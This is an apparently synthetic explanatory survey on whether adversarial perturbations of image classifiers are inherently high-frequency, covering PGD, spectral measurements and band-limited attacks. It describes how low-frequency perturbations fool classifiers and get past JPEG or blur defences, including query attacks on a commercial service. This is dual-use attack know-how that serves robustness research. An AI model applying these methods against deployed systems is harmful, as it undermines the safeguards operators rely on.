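# Are adversarial perturbations inherently high-frequency?

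## What the claim says and the terms it needs

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberately computed change to an image that makes a neural network misclassify it. People usually don't notice the change. Researchers have often described these perturbations as high-frequency noise, meaning fine grain that varies from one pixel to the next rather than smooth shifts of brightness or colour over large areas. Some have therefore built defences that filter out fine grain, reasoning that this will also remove the attack.

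Adversarial perturbations are not inherently high-frequency. Their frequencies depend on the training images, the training method and, to some degree, the network's design, and attackers can build working perturbations with no high frequencies at all. But researchers have used "high-frequency" in at least four senses, and the claim is true in some of these senses for some datasets and models.

### Classifiers, budgets and attacks

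An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list (cat, lorry, and so on). Its prediction is the class with the highest score. Most of this literature studies convolutional networks, which pass small filters across the image and respond to local patterns, and vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and compute how the patches relate. Training adjusts the network's parameters, written θ, to lower a loss L, which is large when the correct class gets a low score.

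An attacker changes the image and leaves θ fixed. If x is the original image and y its correct label, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that makes L(θ, x + δ, y) large while keeping the size of δ at or below a limit ε, the perturbation budget. The L∞ norm measures size as the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm measures it as the square root of the summed squared changes. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) uses L∞ budgets of 8/255 for small images and 4/255 for larger ones, as does *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026). On the usual 0–255 scale, a budget of 8/255 lets every pixel value move up or down by as much as 8. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, so an attack that changes each one by the full 8/255 has an L2 norm of about 1.74, with pixel values rescaled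 to run from 0 to 1. An L2 budget limits the combined change across the whole image, which the attacker can spread over many pixels or concentrate in a few.

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write for the L∞ norm as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right).$$

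The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. The sign function keeps that direction and discards the magnitude. Every value then moves by the step size α, and the projection Π returns any value that exceeds the budget to the nearest allowed value. For example, if a pixel value starts at 120, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2, four upward steps take it to 128. A fifth would take it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the version with a single step of size ε. For an L2 budget, the attacker rescales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking signs, and shrinks the whole perturbation whenever its length exceeds the budget.

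Standard training minimises the average loss on unmodified images. Adversarial training puts the attack inside that minimisation:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

In practice, the developer approximates the inner maximum by running PGD against the current network at every training step, then updates θ on the attacked images.

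PGD needs gradients, which not every attacker has. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "white-box" for an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including any defence its owner has added. A query attacker can only submit images and read the answers, which may be scores for each class or just the final label. A transfer attacker computes the perturbation on a substitute network and hopes it also fools the target. Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack across Datasets*, point out that in most published transfer attacks, the attacker is still assumed to know the target's image size and list of classes.

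### Frequency in images

Spatial frequency is how fast brightness or colour varies across an image. Eight pairs of light and dark stripes across a picture 32 pixels wide have a frequency of 8 cycles per image, or 0.25 cycles per pixel. Across a picture 224 pixels wide, the same eight pairs are still 8 cycles per image, but only about 0.036 cycles per pixel. The unit therefore matters when comparing datasets whose images differ in size. The highest frequency a pixel grid can represent is 0.5 cycles per pixel, where light and dark alternate from one pixel to the next.

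Two transforms convert an image into a sum of waves. The discrete Fourier transform (DFT) of an image with M rows and N columns is

$$F(u,v) = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(m,n)\,e^{-2\pi i(um/M + vn/N)},$$

where u and v count cycles down and across the image, and |F(u,v)|² is, up to a constant, the energy at that frequency. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) uses cosines only. For a single row of N pixels its coefficients are

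$$g_k = \lambda_k\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x_n\cos\frac{(2n+1)k\pi}{2N},\qquad \lambda_0=\sqrt{1/N},\quad \lambda_k=\sqrt{2/N}\ \text{for } k>0,$$

and wave number k makes k/2 cycles along the row. For a whole image one applies it along the rows and then along the columns.

A row of four pixels shows how both work. Consider two perturbations of the row, a = (+1, +1, −1, −1) and b = (+1, −1, +1, −1). Both have L∞ norm 1 and L2 norm 2, so a budget in either norm allows both or neither. The DFT puts all the energy of a at one cycle per row (0.25 cycles per pixel) and all the energy of b at two cycles per row, the maximum. The DCT coefficients of a are 0, 1.85, 0 and −0.77. The squares of the nonzero coefficients are 3.41 and 0.59, so about 85% of the energy of a is in the slowest non-constant wave and 15% is in the fastest. For b, these shares are reversed. In both cases the squares add up to 4, the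 squared L2 norm. This equality holds in general, so an L2 budget, unlike an L∞ budget, divides exactly among frequencies. The DFT and DCT spectra of the same perturbation can differ somewhat because the two transforms use different waves.

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually belong to the same surface and have similar values, so natural images have most of their energy in low frequencies. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) notes that JPEG compression has long exploited this. White noise, with an independent random value at each pixel, spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies.

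Four datasets recur in the evidence. CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Dataset | Image size in pixels | Classes | Highest frequency along one axis, cycles per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 10 | 16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32×32 | 100 | 16 |
| TinyImageNet | 64×64 | 200 | 32 |
| ImageNet | varies; commonly 224×224 at the classifier's input | 1,000 | 112 (at 224×224) |

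Papers differ in how they report frequency. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) uses cycles per image, grouped into octave bands, where each band's upper limit is twice its lower limit. Maiya and colleagues number the 64 waves of an 8×8 DCT block from smoothest to finest.

### How the description arose

The idea seems to have grown out of image compression. In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) noted that practically all image datasets consist of JPEG files. They reasoned that a perturbation would probably push an image out of the set of images that JPEG can produce, and that recompressing it might push it back. Frequency was not part of that hypothesis. They remarked that it would be interesting to compute the DCT of adversarial images, which they had not yet done.

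A year later, the argument was about frequency. In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) argued that JPEG should remove adversarial noise because people usually cannot see the noise and JPEG discards what people do not notice. The compression they used converts the image to brightness and colour channels, lowers the resolution of the colour channels, applies the DCT to small blocks and rounds the coefficients, more coarsely at high frequencies. They likened the result to a selective blur.

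Invisibility limits a perturbation's size and visual pattern but does not fix its frequency. Fine grain of low contrast is hard to see, but so is a smooth brightening of a whole sky by one or two levels out of 255. Maiya and colleagues similarly argue that people assumed imperceptible perturbations had to be high-frequency, and that the early success of blurring and JPEG defences then seemed to confirm it. They add that most of the experiments used CIFAR-10. They call the high-frequency description a "common misconception", a phrase they kept when they retitled the work *Unifying the Harmonic Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Robustness*, and say that the frequencies depend on the dataset.

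Later papers still repeat the claim despite their objection. Zhang, Luo and colleagues write in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness* (International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, 2024) that "it is a consensus that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise", though the same sentence cites Maiya and colleagues against it. *The Shape of Events* (September 2026), a paper on making classifiers rely on shape, describes FGSM and PGD as attacks that target small high-frequency components, with no qualification about data or training.

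### Four versions of the claim

Much of the disagreement comes from running together statements that need different evidence.

The *energy version* is that most of a perturbation's energy lies in high frequencies. Guo and colleagues make a similar claim when they write that unrestricted attack searches "almost exclusively result in high frequency solutions". The energy version is false for a given model and dataset if, across many perturbations from an attack that is free to use every frequency, half the energy or less lies above the line between low and high.

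The share of energy that counts as high-frequency depends heavily on the cut-off. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019), which measures corruptions such as fog and blur on 32×32 images, counts the highest 27×27 square of DFT frequencies as high, or 729 out of 1,024. Maiya and colleagues count waves 33 to 63, or 31 of their 64. White noise would be 71% high-frequency under the first definition and 48% under the second. Most of the energy in plain random noise can therefore count as high-frequency, so a measured share means little without the cut-off and, ideally, the white-noise share for comparison.

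Yin and colleagues use "high" and "low" for corruptions only on a relative scale, because natural images are so concentrated in low frequencies. Their conclusion about attacks on standardly trained models is also relative, namely that the perturbations are "more high-frequency in nature". The *relative version* of the claim, that perturbations hold a larger share of high frequencies than natural images do, is much weaker than the energy version. If photographs had 5% of their energy above the cut-off and perturbations 30% (invented figures), the relative version would be true and the energy version false. The relative version is false only if the perturbations' high-frequency share is no larger than that of the images, so even white noise satisfies it easily. Qin and colleagues omit the comparison when they summarise a paper whose details match that of Yin and colleagues as having demonstrated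 that perturbations "are high frequency signals".

The *efficiency version* is that high-frequency perturbations can be smaller than low-frequency ones and still fool the model. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for it in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* in the case of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They argue that attacks drift towards middle and high frequencies because smaller changes do damage there. Band-limited attacks, whose perturbations may use only a chosen range of frequencies, can test this. If low-frequency attacks succeed as often as high-frequency ones under the same limit on perturbation size, measured in the same norm, the efficiency version is false for that model. Another test is to compare margins between bands. A margin is the smallest L2 perturbation within a given set of directions that changes the model's decision. The bands should contain equal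 numbers of waves, since a band with more waves gives the attacker more options.

The energy version could hold without the efficiency version. With a cut-off halfway along each axis of the DCT, three quarters of an image's waves lie above it, so most of a perturbation's energy would be in high frequencies even if every wave were equally useful to an attacker.

The *necessity version*, which defences depend on, is the claim that attacks need high frequencies, so removing these from the input makes the model safe. Das and colleagues' hopes for JPEG compression point this way, and *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) still suggests that simply filtering out middle and high frequencies can effectively reduce the vulnerability of convolutional networks. An attacker would refute the claim by reliably fooling the model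 within an ordinary budget, using only low frequencies. An attacker who knows about the filter and still fools the filter and classifier together would also refute the promise of safety. A filter that undoes a perturbation computed for the unfiltered model is much weaker evidence for the claim, because the attacker did not know about the filter.

"Inherently" makes any of the four statements harder to defend, because the statement then has to hold for all data, models and training methods. One well-measured exception refutes it, though the statement without "inherently" may still be true of, say, standardly trained networks on CIFAR-10. Nie and colleagues ask why perturbations "inherently gravitate" to the middle and high frequencies, but then concede that training data, training method and architecture all shape the preference. They find the preference consistent across large pre-trained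 models that match images with text, which is a narrower claim than that it is inherent.

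## The frequency spectrum of unrestricted attacks

The most direct way to test the energy and relative versions of the claim is to run an attack that may use every frequency and measure how the perturbation's energy is distributed across frequencies. Several groups have done this, and most of the apparent conflict between their results comes from differences in which attack they ran, where they drew the line between low and high frequencies, and what they compared the perturbation with.

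### From attack to spectrum

A typical measurement goes like this:

1. Run the attack on each test image. Researchers often keep only the attacks that changed the model's prediction.
2. Subtract the original image from the attacked one, which leaves the perturbation.
3. Apply the DFT or DCT to each colour channel of the perturbation, and take the magnitude |F(u,v)| or the energy |F(u,v)|² at each frequency.
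4. Average over channels and images. This has to come after the transform, because perturbations of different images would largely cancel if one averaged them first.
5. Group the frequencies. DFT frequencies at the same distance √(u² + v²) from zero form a ring, and one can sum or average the energy in each ring, or in wider bands.

A perturbation's spectrum looks flatter when plotted as magnitude than as energy, because energy is the square of magnitude. If the magnitude is three times as large at low frequencies as at high ones, the energy is nine times as large.

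The results differ even more between summing and averaging over rings, because the number of waves in a ring grows in proportion to its radius. White noise therefore gives a flat line when averaged over each ring and a rising line when summed. In a 224×224-pixel image, the octave from 56 to 112 cycles per image contains about 75% of all the waves up to 112 cycles, and those below 3.5 cycles make up 0.1%.

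*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, one of the more careful recent measurements, ran PGD with an L∞ budget of 4/255 against versions of ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, trained on 50 ImageNet classes. Each spectrum is based on roughly 1,900 successful attacks. Perturbation power was low at the lowest frequencies and rose towards the highest, and the profile barely changed with budgets of 3/255 and 5/255, with L2 PGD or with FGSM. But the paper describes the step that combines power within each frequency ring as a sum in one place and as an average in another. If it was an average, the perturbations had more energy per wave at high frequencies than at low ones, which would strongly support the energy version of the claim. If it was a sum, white noise would also have given a rising curve, because higher-frequency rings contain more waves,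 and so would a perturbation whose energy per wave falls as the inverse square root of frequency.

### Two networks, two spectra

Yin and colleagues used PGD to attack a standardly trained network and an adversarially trained one on every test image. These were probably CIFAR-10 networks, since the paper has no results for an adversarially trained ImageNet model. For each network, they averaged the DFT magnitudes of the perturbations over the images it misclassified after the attack.

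For the standardly trained network, the perturbations had a nearly uniform spectrum, similar to that of white noise, so they were high-frequency only relative to natural images. For the adversarially trained network, the perturbations shifted towards low frequencies and had a spectrum resembling that of natural images.

The second spectrum seriously undermines the claim that adversarial perturbations are inherently high-frequency. PGD does not always produce high-frequency noise, because the result depends on the network that supplies the gradients. However, Yin and colleagues do not state the budget, and they judge the resemblance to natural images from pictures of the spectra, without quantifying it. The pictures show mean magnitudes, so readers can't determine energy shares from them.

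The more recent *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* reports a similar result using 20 PGD steps under an L∞ budget. Perturbations for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network have weaker high frequencies than those for the standardly trained one. On ImageNet, perturbations for the standardly trained network, a vision transformer, had less high-frequency content than those for its CIFAR-10 counterpart. The paper rescales every spectrum to run from 0 to 1, so only the shapes are comparable. If the rescaling maps the smallest value to 0, it also exaggerates small differences, so a spectrum that varies by 2% from its lowest to its highest point would fill the whole colour scale.

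### How much of a flat spectrum is high-frequency?

If a perturbation's spectrum is flat, the high-frequency share of its energy equals the share of waves above the cut-off. With the cut-off halfway along both DCT axes, 256 of the 1,024 waves in a 32×32 image are low-frequency, so 75% of the energy is high-frequency.

If one instead orders the 64 waves of each 8×8 block from smoothest to finest and splits the list in the middle, the same perturbation scores 50%, so the energy version of the claim changes from true to false.

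The difference arises because images have two dimensions, so halving the frequency range along both axes leaves a quarter of the waves. For the low region to contain half of them, the cut-off would have to be at 1/√2, or about 71%, of the range along each axis.

In *SRAP* (Cho, Ko and Kang, 2026), comparing the perturbations with white noise changes the conclusion about their frequency. The paper uses PGD perturbations to protect photographs of faces from face-swapping software, so the targets are networks that encode images and identities, not classifiers. On ten photographs, cut into 8×8 blocks, 42.12% of the perturbation energy was high-frequency. A frequency counts as high if the standard JPEG table for brightness gives it a rounding step of 40 or more. This is true of 41 of the table's 64 entries, so white noise would have 64% of its energy in high frequencies. The perturbations were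 therefore less high-frequency than white noise and had most of their energy in low frequencies, even though the paper starts from the premise that PGD noise contains visible high-frequency grain.

Both observations can be correct. Cho and colleagues also used the singular-value decomposition to split each perturbation into 512 simple patterns, ordered by how much energy they contribute. The first 50 held 83% of the energy, and 31% of that was high-frequency. The rest held 17%, and 93% of that was high-frequency. So the main part of the perturbation was fairly smooth, with a grainy remainder on top that may well be what people notice. The study used ten images and an unusual target, so it is weak evidence about classifiers, but it is a good reason not to read "42% high-frequency" as a lot.

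### How the attack shapes the spectrum

Yin and colleagues present their spectra with a warning that the statistics of adversarial perturbations are not well defined, because they depend on how the attacker constructs the perturbation. They add that this difficulty has led to many false claims about methods for detecting attacks.

The sign step in L∞ attacks is a simple example. Suppose that the gradient along a row of pixels is a pure cosine. FGSM and PGD keep only its sign, which turns the smooth wave into a square wave:

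$$\mathrm{sgn}(\cos t) = \frac{4}{\pi}\left(\cos t - \frac{1}{3}\cos 3t + \frac{1}{5}\cos 5t - \dots\right).$$

The square wave has a mean energy of 1. A cosine of amplitude A has a mean energy of A²/2, so the original frequency retains (4/π)²/2 = 8/π², or about 81%. The other 19% is now at higher odd multiples of that frequency, with about 9% at three times and 3% at five times.

The numbers shift slightly on a pixel grid. For a cosine that makes 2 cycles across 32 pixels, shifted so that no pixel is exactly zero, the sign step leaves 82% of the energy at 2 cycles per image and puts 10% at 6 cycles, 4.5% at 10 and 3% at 14. At 8 cycles per image, the sign step changes only the scale, because the wave's pixel values are already proportional to the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1). So the sign step makes smooth gradients look finer than they are, and has less effect on gradients that are already fine.

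The effect can be larger for real gradients, which mix many waves. If the gradient's values behave like Gaussian noise, the arcsine law implies that 2/π of the energy, about 64%, keeps the gradient's own spectrum, while the other 36% spreads over a wider range of frequencies. These percentages don't apply exactly to a finished PGD perturbation, because PGD adds up several sign steps and clips whatever exceeds the budget.

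Most of the measured high-frequency content probably doesn't come from the sign step, at least in the ResNet-18 experiments described above. L2 PGD normally doesn't use the sign of the gradient, and it gave nearly the same profile there as L∞ PGD.

The choice between FGSM and PGD also appears to affect the spectrum, though the evidence is thin. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) presents a detector that responds to fine variation between neighbouring pixels. On a single photograph of peppers, FGSM raised the detector's reading more than PGD did. The paper attributes this to FGSM changing every pixel by the full ε, whereas PGD changes some by less. But this makes the FGSM perturbation larger in general, at low frequencies as well as high ones, so the higher reading doesn't show that FGSM puts a larger *share* of its energy into high frequencies.

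Moving the search out of pixel space has a bigger effect. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov et al., 2026) uses the part of the image generator Stable Diffusion that compresses an image into a short code and decodes it. The attack changes the code, decodes it, and measures a substitute classifier's loss on the result. The decoder turns small changes in the code into smooth changes in the image, so the perturbations are mostly low-frequency, whereas attacks computed directly on pixels retain more high frequencies. With a ResNet-50 as the substitute, the attack succeeded 89.9% of the time on average across nine ImageNet classifiers, including the substitute, compared with 83.4% for the best competing attack.

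This attack is not unrestricted in the way PGD is. Shaar and colleagues smooth the change of code every ten steps, which pushes the perturbation further towards low frequencies, and they penalise pixel changes above 16/255 but do not forbid them. The result still supports the warning. Against the same kind of standardly trained classifier, PGD finds fine-grained perturbations while this attack finds smooth shapes, so the spectrum of PGD perturbations depends on PGD as well as on the network.

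### Comparing the attacked image with the original

Some researchers measure how much the attack changes the image in each frequency band, relative to the original, rather than the perturbation's own spectrum. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025), for instance, expresses the change in amplitude as a percentage of the original amplitude, because image amplitudes fall steeply with frequency. This is sensible for restoring a clean image, since it shows how much of the original content survives in each band, but it is a poor measure of where the perturbation's energy lies.

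Suppose an image has an amplitude of 1,000 at some low frequency and 1 at some high frequency, and a perturbation adds a wave of amplitude 1 at each, a quarter of a cycle out of step with the image. The low-frequency amplitude rises from 1,000 to 1,000.0005 and the high-frequency amplitude from 1 to about 1.41. The perturbation has the same amplitude at both frequencies, but comparing the image's amplitudes before and after shows a change of about 41% at the high frequency and almost none at the low one.

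Chen and colleagues also use the original images as the baseline. They average the logarithm of the amplitude over 1,000 images and subtract this from the same average for the attacked versions, which gives the logarithm of a ratio. They find the differences mainly in middle and high frequencies. Attacks on an adversarially trained model also increased the amplitude at high frequencies, but less than attacks on a standard model did, and they increased it more at low and middle frequencies.

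They use ordinary attacks: FGSM, 20-step PGD and AutoAttack (a standard set of attacks that includes a form of PGD), all with an L∞ budget of 8/255, and an L2 attack. But a perturbation with a flat spectrum would also have produced a difference concentrated in high frequencies, so the result for the standard model fits well with the nearly uniform spectrum that Yin and colleagues measured. The result supports the relative version of the claim but doesn't settle the energy version.

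A second experiment by Chen and colleagues avoids the baseline problem. On CIFAR-10, they built hybrid images with the attacked image's frequencies up to some radius and the original's beyond it, then widened the radius. Accuracy fell mainly because of the attacked image's middle and high frequencies for a standardly trained ResNet-18, and because of its low and middle frequencies for an adversarially trained one. This is evidence about which part of a given perturbation lowers accuracy, so it is more informative than a spectrum. But it covers only the perturbations that the attack found, and an attacker restricted to low frequencies would have looked for different ones.

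### The wavelet study

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* that perturbations concentrate in the upper part of the low-frequency band. This seems to fit neither the view that perturbations are simply high-frequency nor the view that they are simply low-frequency.

One study used FGSM and PGD to attack four convolutional networks with standard training (VGG16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and InceptionV3), on 1,000 correctly classified images each from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It does not state the perturbation budget. The study split the original and attacked images into frequency bands with wavelet packets, which filter a signal into a lower-frequency half (a) and a higher-frequency half (d), then split each half again. Three rounds give eight bands, with labels such as "aaa" and "daa". For each band, the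 study computed the cosine similarity between the original and attacked coefficients, which is 1 if the attack changes nothing except the overall scale. The lowest similarities were in the second-round band da and the two bands it splits into, daa and dad.

The abstract places the perturbations in the high-frequency components of low-frequency bands, but the conclusion places them in the lower-frequency components of high-frequency bands. The published averages suggest that both descriptions are wrong.

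If the perturbation is roughly uncorrelated with the image, the similarity of a band should lie between those of its two parts. The upper half, d, has an average similarity of 0.78. If the first letter of a label stands for the first split, the parts of d are da (0.68) and dd (0.82), and 0.78 lies between them. If the last letter stood for the first split, the parts would be ad (0.93) and dd (0.82), both above 0.78. So da, daa and dad come from the upper half of the spectrum.

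After each split, the method keeps only every second value. The fastest wave, (+1, −1, +1, −1), then becomes (+1, +1), which looks constant, so the next split puts it in the "low" part. This reverses the order of frequencies within the upper half, so daa contains the highest frequencies. The averages over all datasets, networks and attacks, with the bands in their true order, are as follows.

| Approximate frequency, cycles per pixel | Band | Average cosine similarity |
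|---|---|---|
| 0–0.06 | aaa | 0.9996 |
| 0.06–0.13 | aad | 0.9713 |
| 0.13–0.19 | add | 0.9385 |
| 0.19–0.25 | ada | 0.8994 |
| 0.25–0.31 | dda | 0.8506 |
| 0.31–0.38 | ddd | 0.7702 |
| 0.38–0.44 | dad | 0.6915 |
| 0.44–0.50 | daa | 0.6473 |

Similarity falls at every step up in frequency. This ordering is an inference from the published numbers that Zhang and colleagues do not draw, but it fits the averages far better than either of their descriptions. On this reading, the attack changes the image more, relative to its original content, as frequency rises, and the upper part of the low band does not stand out.

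That still isn't the energy version. If r is the ratio of the perturbation's energy to the image's energy in a band, and the two are uncorrelated, the similarity is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r}}.$$

The ratio r rises more than a thousandfold from the lowest band to the highest, from about 0.0008 (a similarity of 0.9996) to about 1.4 (a similarity of 0.6473). It would also rise steeply for a white-noise perturbation, because photographs have so little energy at high frequencies. The wavelet study is therefore good evidence for the relative version, across three datasets and four networks with standard training, but it doesn't show where most of the perturbation's energy is.

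### Which versions a spectrum can test

A spectrum can test the energy version of the claim if it shows energy rather than magnitude. In Yin and colleagues' results, perturbations against the standardly trained network have a nearly uniform spectrum, so the energy version is true under some ordinary cut-offs and false under others. Perturbations against their adversarially trained network have a spectrum that resembles that of natural images. If the resemblance is close, the energy version is false for these perturbations under any cut-off that puts most of a photograph's energy in the low band.

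Perturbations for standardly trained classifiers are more concentrated at high frequencies than natural images in all three studies that make the comparison. For adversarially trained classifiers, Yin and colleagues find that the perturbations resemble natural images, while Chen and colleagues still find some excess at high frequencies. Both could be right if the power of these perturbations falls off with frequency much faster than that of white noise but a little more slowly than that of photographs.

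The efficiency version is harder. There is an argument for reading it off a spectrum, and *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* relies on it: an attacker with a limited budget should spend it on the frequencies to which the model is most sensitive. For a linear model and an L2 budget this is exactly right. Let h be the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival, and let a perturbation δ reduce that lead by g·δ. The smallest perturbation that removes the lead points along g and has length h/‖g‖, so its spectrum is the spectrum of g. If the attacker may use only a band that holds a share s of the energy of g, the smallest perturbation becomes

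$$\frac{h}{\|g\|\sqrt{s}},$$

which is 1/√s times as long as the unrestricted one.

For a flat spectrum with 25% of its energy below the cut-off, this means that an attack confined to the high band needs 1.15 times the unrestricted budget, and one confined to the low band needs twice that budget. The high band is more efficient only because it contains three times as many waves, each exactly as useful as a wave in the low band.

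Neural networks are not linear, and their sensitivity can change as the perturbation grows, so a spectrum gives only a guess about efficiency, and that guess can be badly wrong. Zhang and colleagues also built a query attack that changes chosen wavelet bands, and tested it on one band at a time against a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded on 95.5% of images, with an average of 182 queries, when it changed only aaa, the lowest band. It succeeded on 63.7%, with an average of 263 queries, when it changed only daa, the band where FGSM and PGD had changed the images most in relative terms. The daa perturbations also had a larger average L2 norm (2.20 against 1.79). The perturbations were large, with a maximum pixel change of about 0.12 in the lowest band, nearly four times 8/255, so the result may not carry over to ordinary budgets.

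The spectrum of an unrestricted attack cannot establish that adversarial perturbations must be high-frequency, because it only shows what the attacker chose when every frequency was available. In the linear example, three quarters of the energy is high-frequency, yet an attacker who cannot use the high band still succeeds with twice the budget. If only 5% of the energy were in the low band, about 4.5 times the budget would be enough.

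## Attacks confined to one frequency band

Barring an attack from using high frequencies shows whether it needs them, and the extra budget it then requires helps to test the efficiency version of the claim. Low-frequency attacks have succeeded against an ImageNet classifier, CLIP and a model that answers questions about images. The extra budget varies a lot. The attack on the ImageNet classifier needed about 1.6 times the L2 norm of an unrestricted attack, while the one on CLIP needed eight times the L∞ budget of a high-frequency attack.

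### How to confine a perturbation

Guo and colleagues confine an attack by filtering its gradient:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, as usual.
2. Apply the DCT to each colour channel of the gradient.
3. Keep the coefficients in the lowest fraction r of each axis and set all others to zero.
4. Apply the inverse DCT, and use the result in place of the original gradient.

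If D is the transform and M is the mask that sets the unwanted coefficients to zero, the filtered gradient is

$$g_B = D^{-1} M D\, g.$$

A row of four pixels with gradient (4, 0, 2, −2) has DCT coefficients 2, 3.38, 0 and 2.93. Keeping only the first two, which are the lowest frequencies, and transforming back gives about (3.2, 1.9, 0.1, −1.2), a smooth slope without the original zigzag. This filtered gradient has 64% of the original energy, and the rest was in the highest-frequency coefficient. An attack confined to high frequencies keeps the last two coefficients instead.

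If the attacker takes plain steps along the filtered gradient, the perturbation stays within the band, because a sum of low-frequency waves contains only low frequencies. The DCT also preserves lengths, so filtering the gradient is equivalent to running gradient descent on only the retained coefficients.

PGD with an L∞ budget is messier. Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, write the general form of a frequency-based PGD attack as

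$$\delta^{k+1} = \Pi\left(\delta^k + \gamma\,\mathrm{norm}\left(\nabla_\delta L(D^{-1}\,\mathrm{mask}(D(x+\delta^k)),\,y)\right)\right),$$

where γ is the step size and "norm" means taking signs for an L∞ budget or rescaling for an L2 budget. The mask applies to the whole image here, so the network sees a filtered picture while the attacker computes the gradient. With a fixed mask that keeps some frequencies and removes the rest, the gradient lies entirely within the band. But the sign step then puts some of the energy back outside. Some attacks of this form use random masks, so a "frequency-based" attack isn't necessarily a band-limited one.

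One remedy is to filter the perturbation after the sign step and then clip it to the budget. Clipping can also add energy outside the band, but only a little. If a single wave's amplitude is 1.5 times the budget, about 98% of the clipped wave's energy is still at the original frequency.

### Low-frequency attacks on an ImageNet classifier

Guo and colleagues first tested random noise, which requires no gradient. They drew noise of a fixed L2 norm from the lowest fraction r of DCT frequencies along each axis, added it to 1,000 random ImageNet images, and recorded how often it fooled a ResNet-50. The success rate was highest near r = 1/8 and lowest when the noise was drawn from all frequencies. For a 224×224 image, r = 1/8 includes waves of up to 13.5 cycles per image along each axis.

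For a locally linear model, this experiment measures sensitivity per wave. Random noise δ from a band of k waves typically changes the model's lead for the correct class by about

$$\frac{\|\delta\|\,\|g_B\|}{\sqrt{k}},$$

which depends on the average energy of the gradient per wave and not on the number of waves. So this ResNet-50 was more sensitive to a typical low-frequency wave than to a typical wave from the whole spectrum, the opposite of what the efficiency version predicts. However, the noise was large. At the top of the range tested, the typical change per pixel value was about 13/255. Networks may respond differently to the much smaller perturbations that optimised attacks find.

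In the second experiment, Guo and colleagues used such an attack, the Carlini-Wagner attack, with the filtered gradient. It minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty that disappears once another class beats the correct one by a chosen amount. The aim is a small perturbation that is just sufficient, rather than the largest loss within a fixed budget. The last two columns below are calculations from their results, and the last one shows what a linear model with a flat gradient spectrum would need.

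| Fraction of each axis kept | Highest frequency along an axis, cycles per image | Coefficients available | Success rate | Mean squared error | L2 norm relative to unrestricted attack | The same for a flat gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 111.5 | 150,528 | 100% | 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 13.5 | 2,352 | 100% | 6.94 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 | 8 |
| 1/16 | 6.5 | 588 | 95.5% | 1.61 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 | 16 |
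| 1/32 | 3 | 147 | 56.0% | 1.56 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 | 32 |

When restricted to 1/64 of the dimensions, the attack still fooled the network on every image. The typical change per pixel value rose from about 1.3/255 to about 2.1/255, just over half the typical change made by an L∞ attack that uses its full budget of 4/255 at every pixel. This is strong evidence against the necessity version of the claim for a standardly trained ImageNet classifier. Even when limited to waves of at most three cycles per image, which are too coarse to form any texture, the attack succeeded more than half the time.

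Low frequencies also help attackers who can't compute gradients. The boundary attack starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves towards the original by trying random steps. When Guo and colleagues drew those steps from low frequencies, the attack needed a median of about 1,000 queries to reach an imperceptible change on ResNet-50, a quarter of the usual number. Sampling from low frequencies also roughly halved the queries needed by an attack that estimates the gradient from random samples. Guo and colleagues also fooled Google's commercial image-recognition service with about 1,000 queries.

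Guo and colleagues argue that the smaller search space alone doesn't explain the savings. They cite Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), who found that confining gradient-based attacks to high frequencies doesn't bring the same benefit.

### What confinement costs

Under the linear formula from the previous section, an attack confined to a band that holds a share s of the gradient's energy needs 1/√s times the L2 norm of an unrestricted attack. If the gradient's energy is spread evenly across the waves, an attack confined to the lowest-frequency 1/64 of them needs √64 = 8 times the norm. The mean squared errors give a factor of only √(6.94/2.78), or about 1.6.

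Solving the formula for the low-frequency block's share of the gradient's energy gives about 40%. A typical wave in the block would then carry roughly 40 times as much of that energy as a typical wave outside it. If this is roughly right, the ResNet-50 was far more sensitive to a typical low-frequency wave than to a typical high-frequency one.

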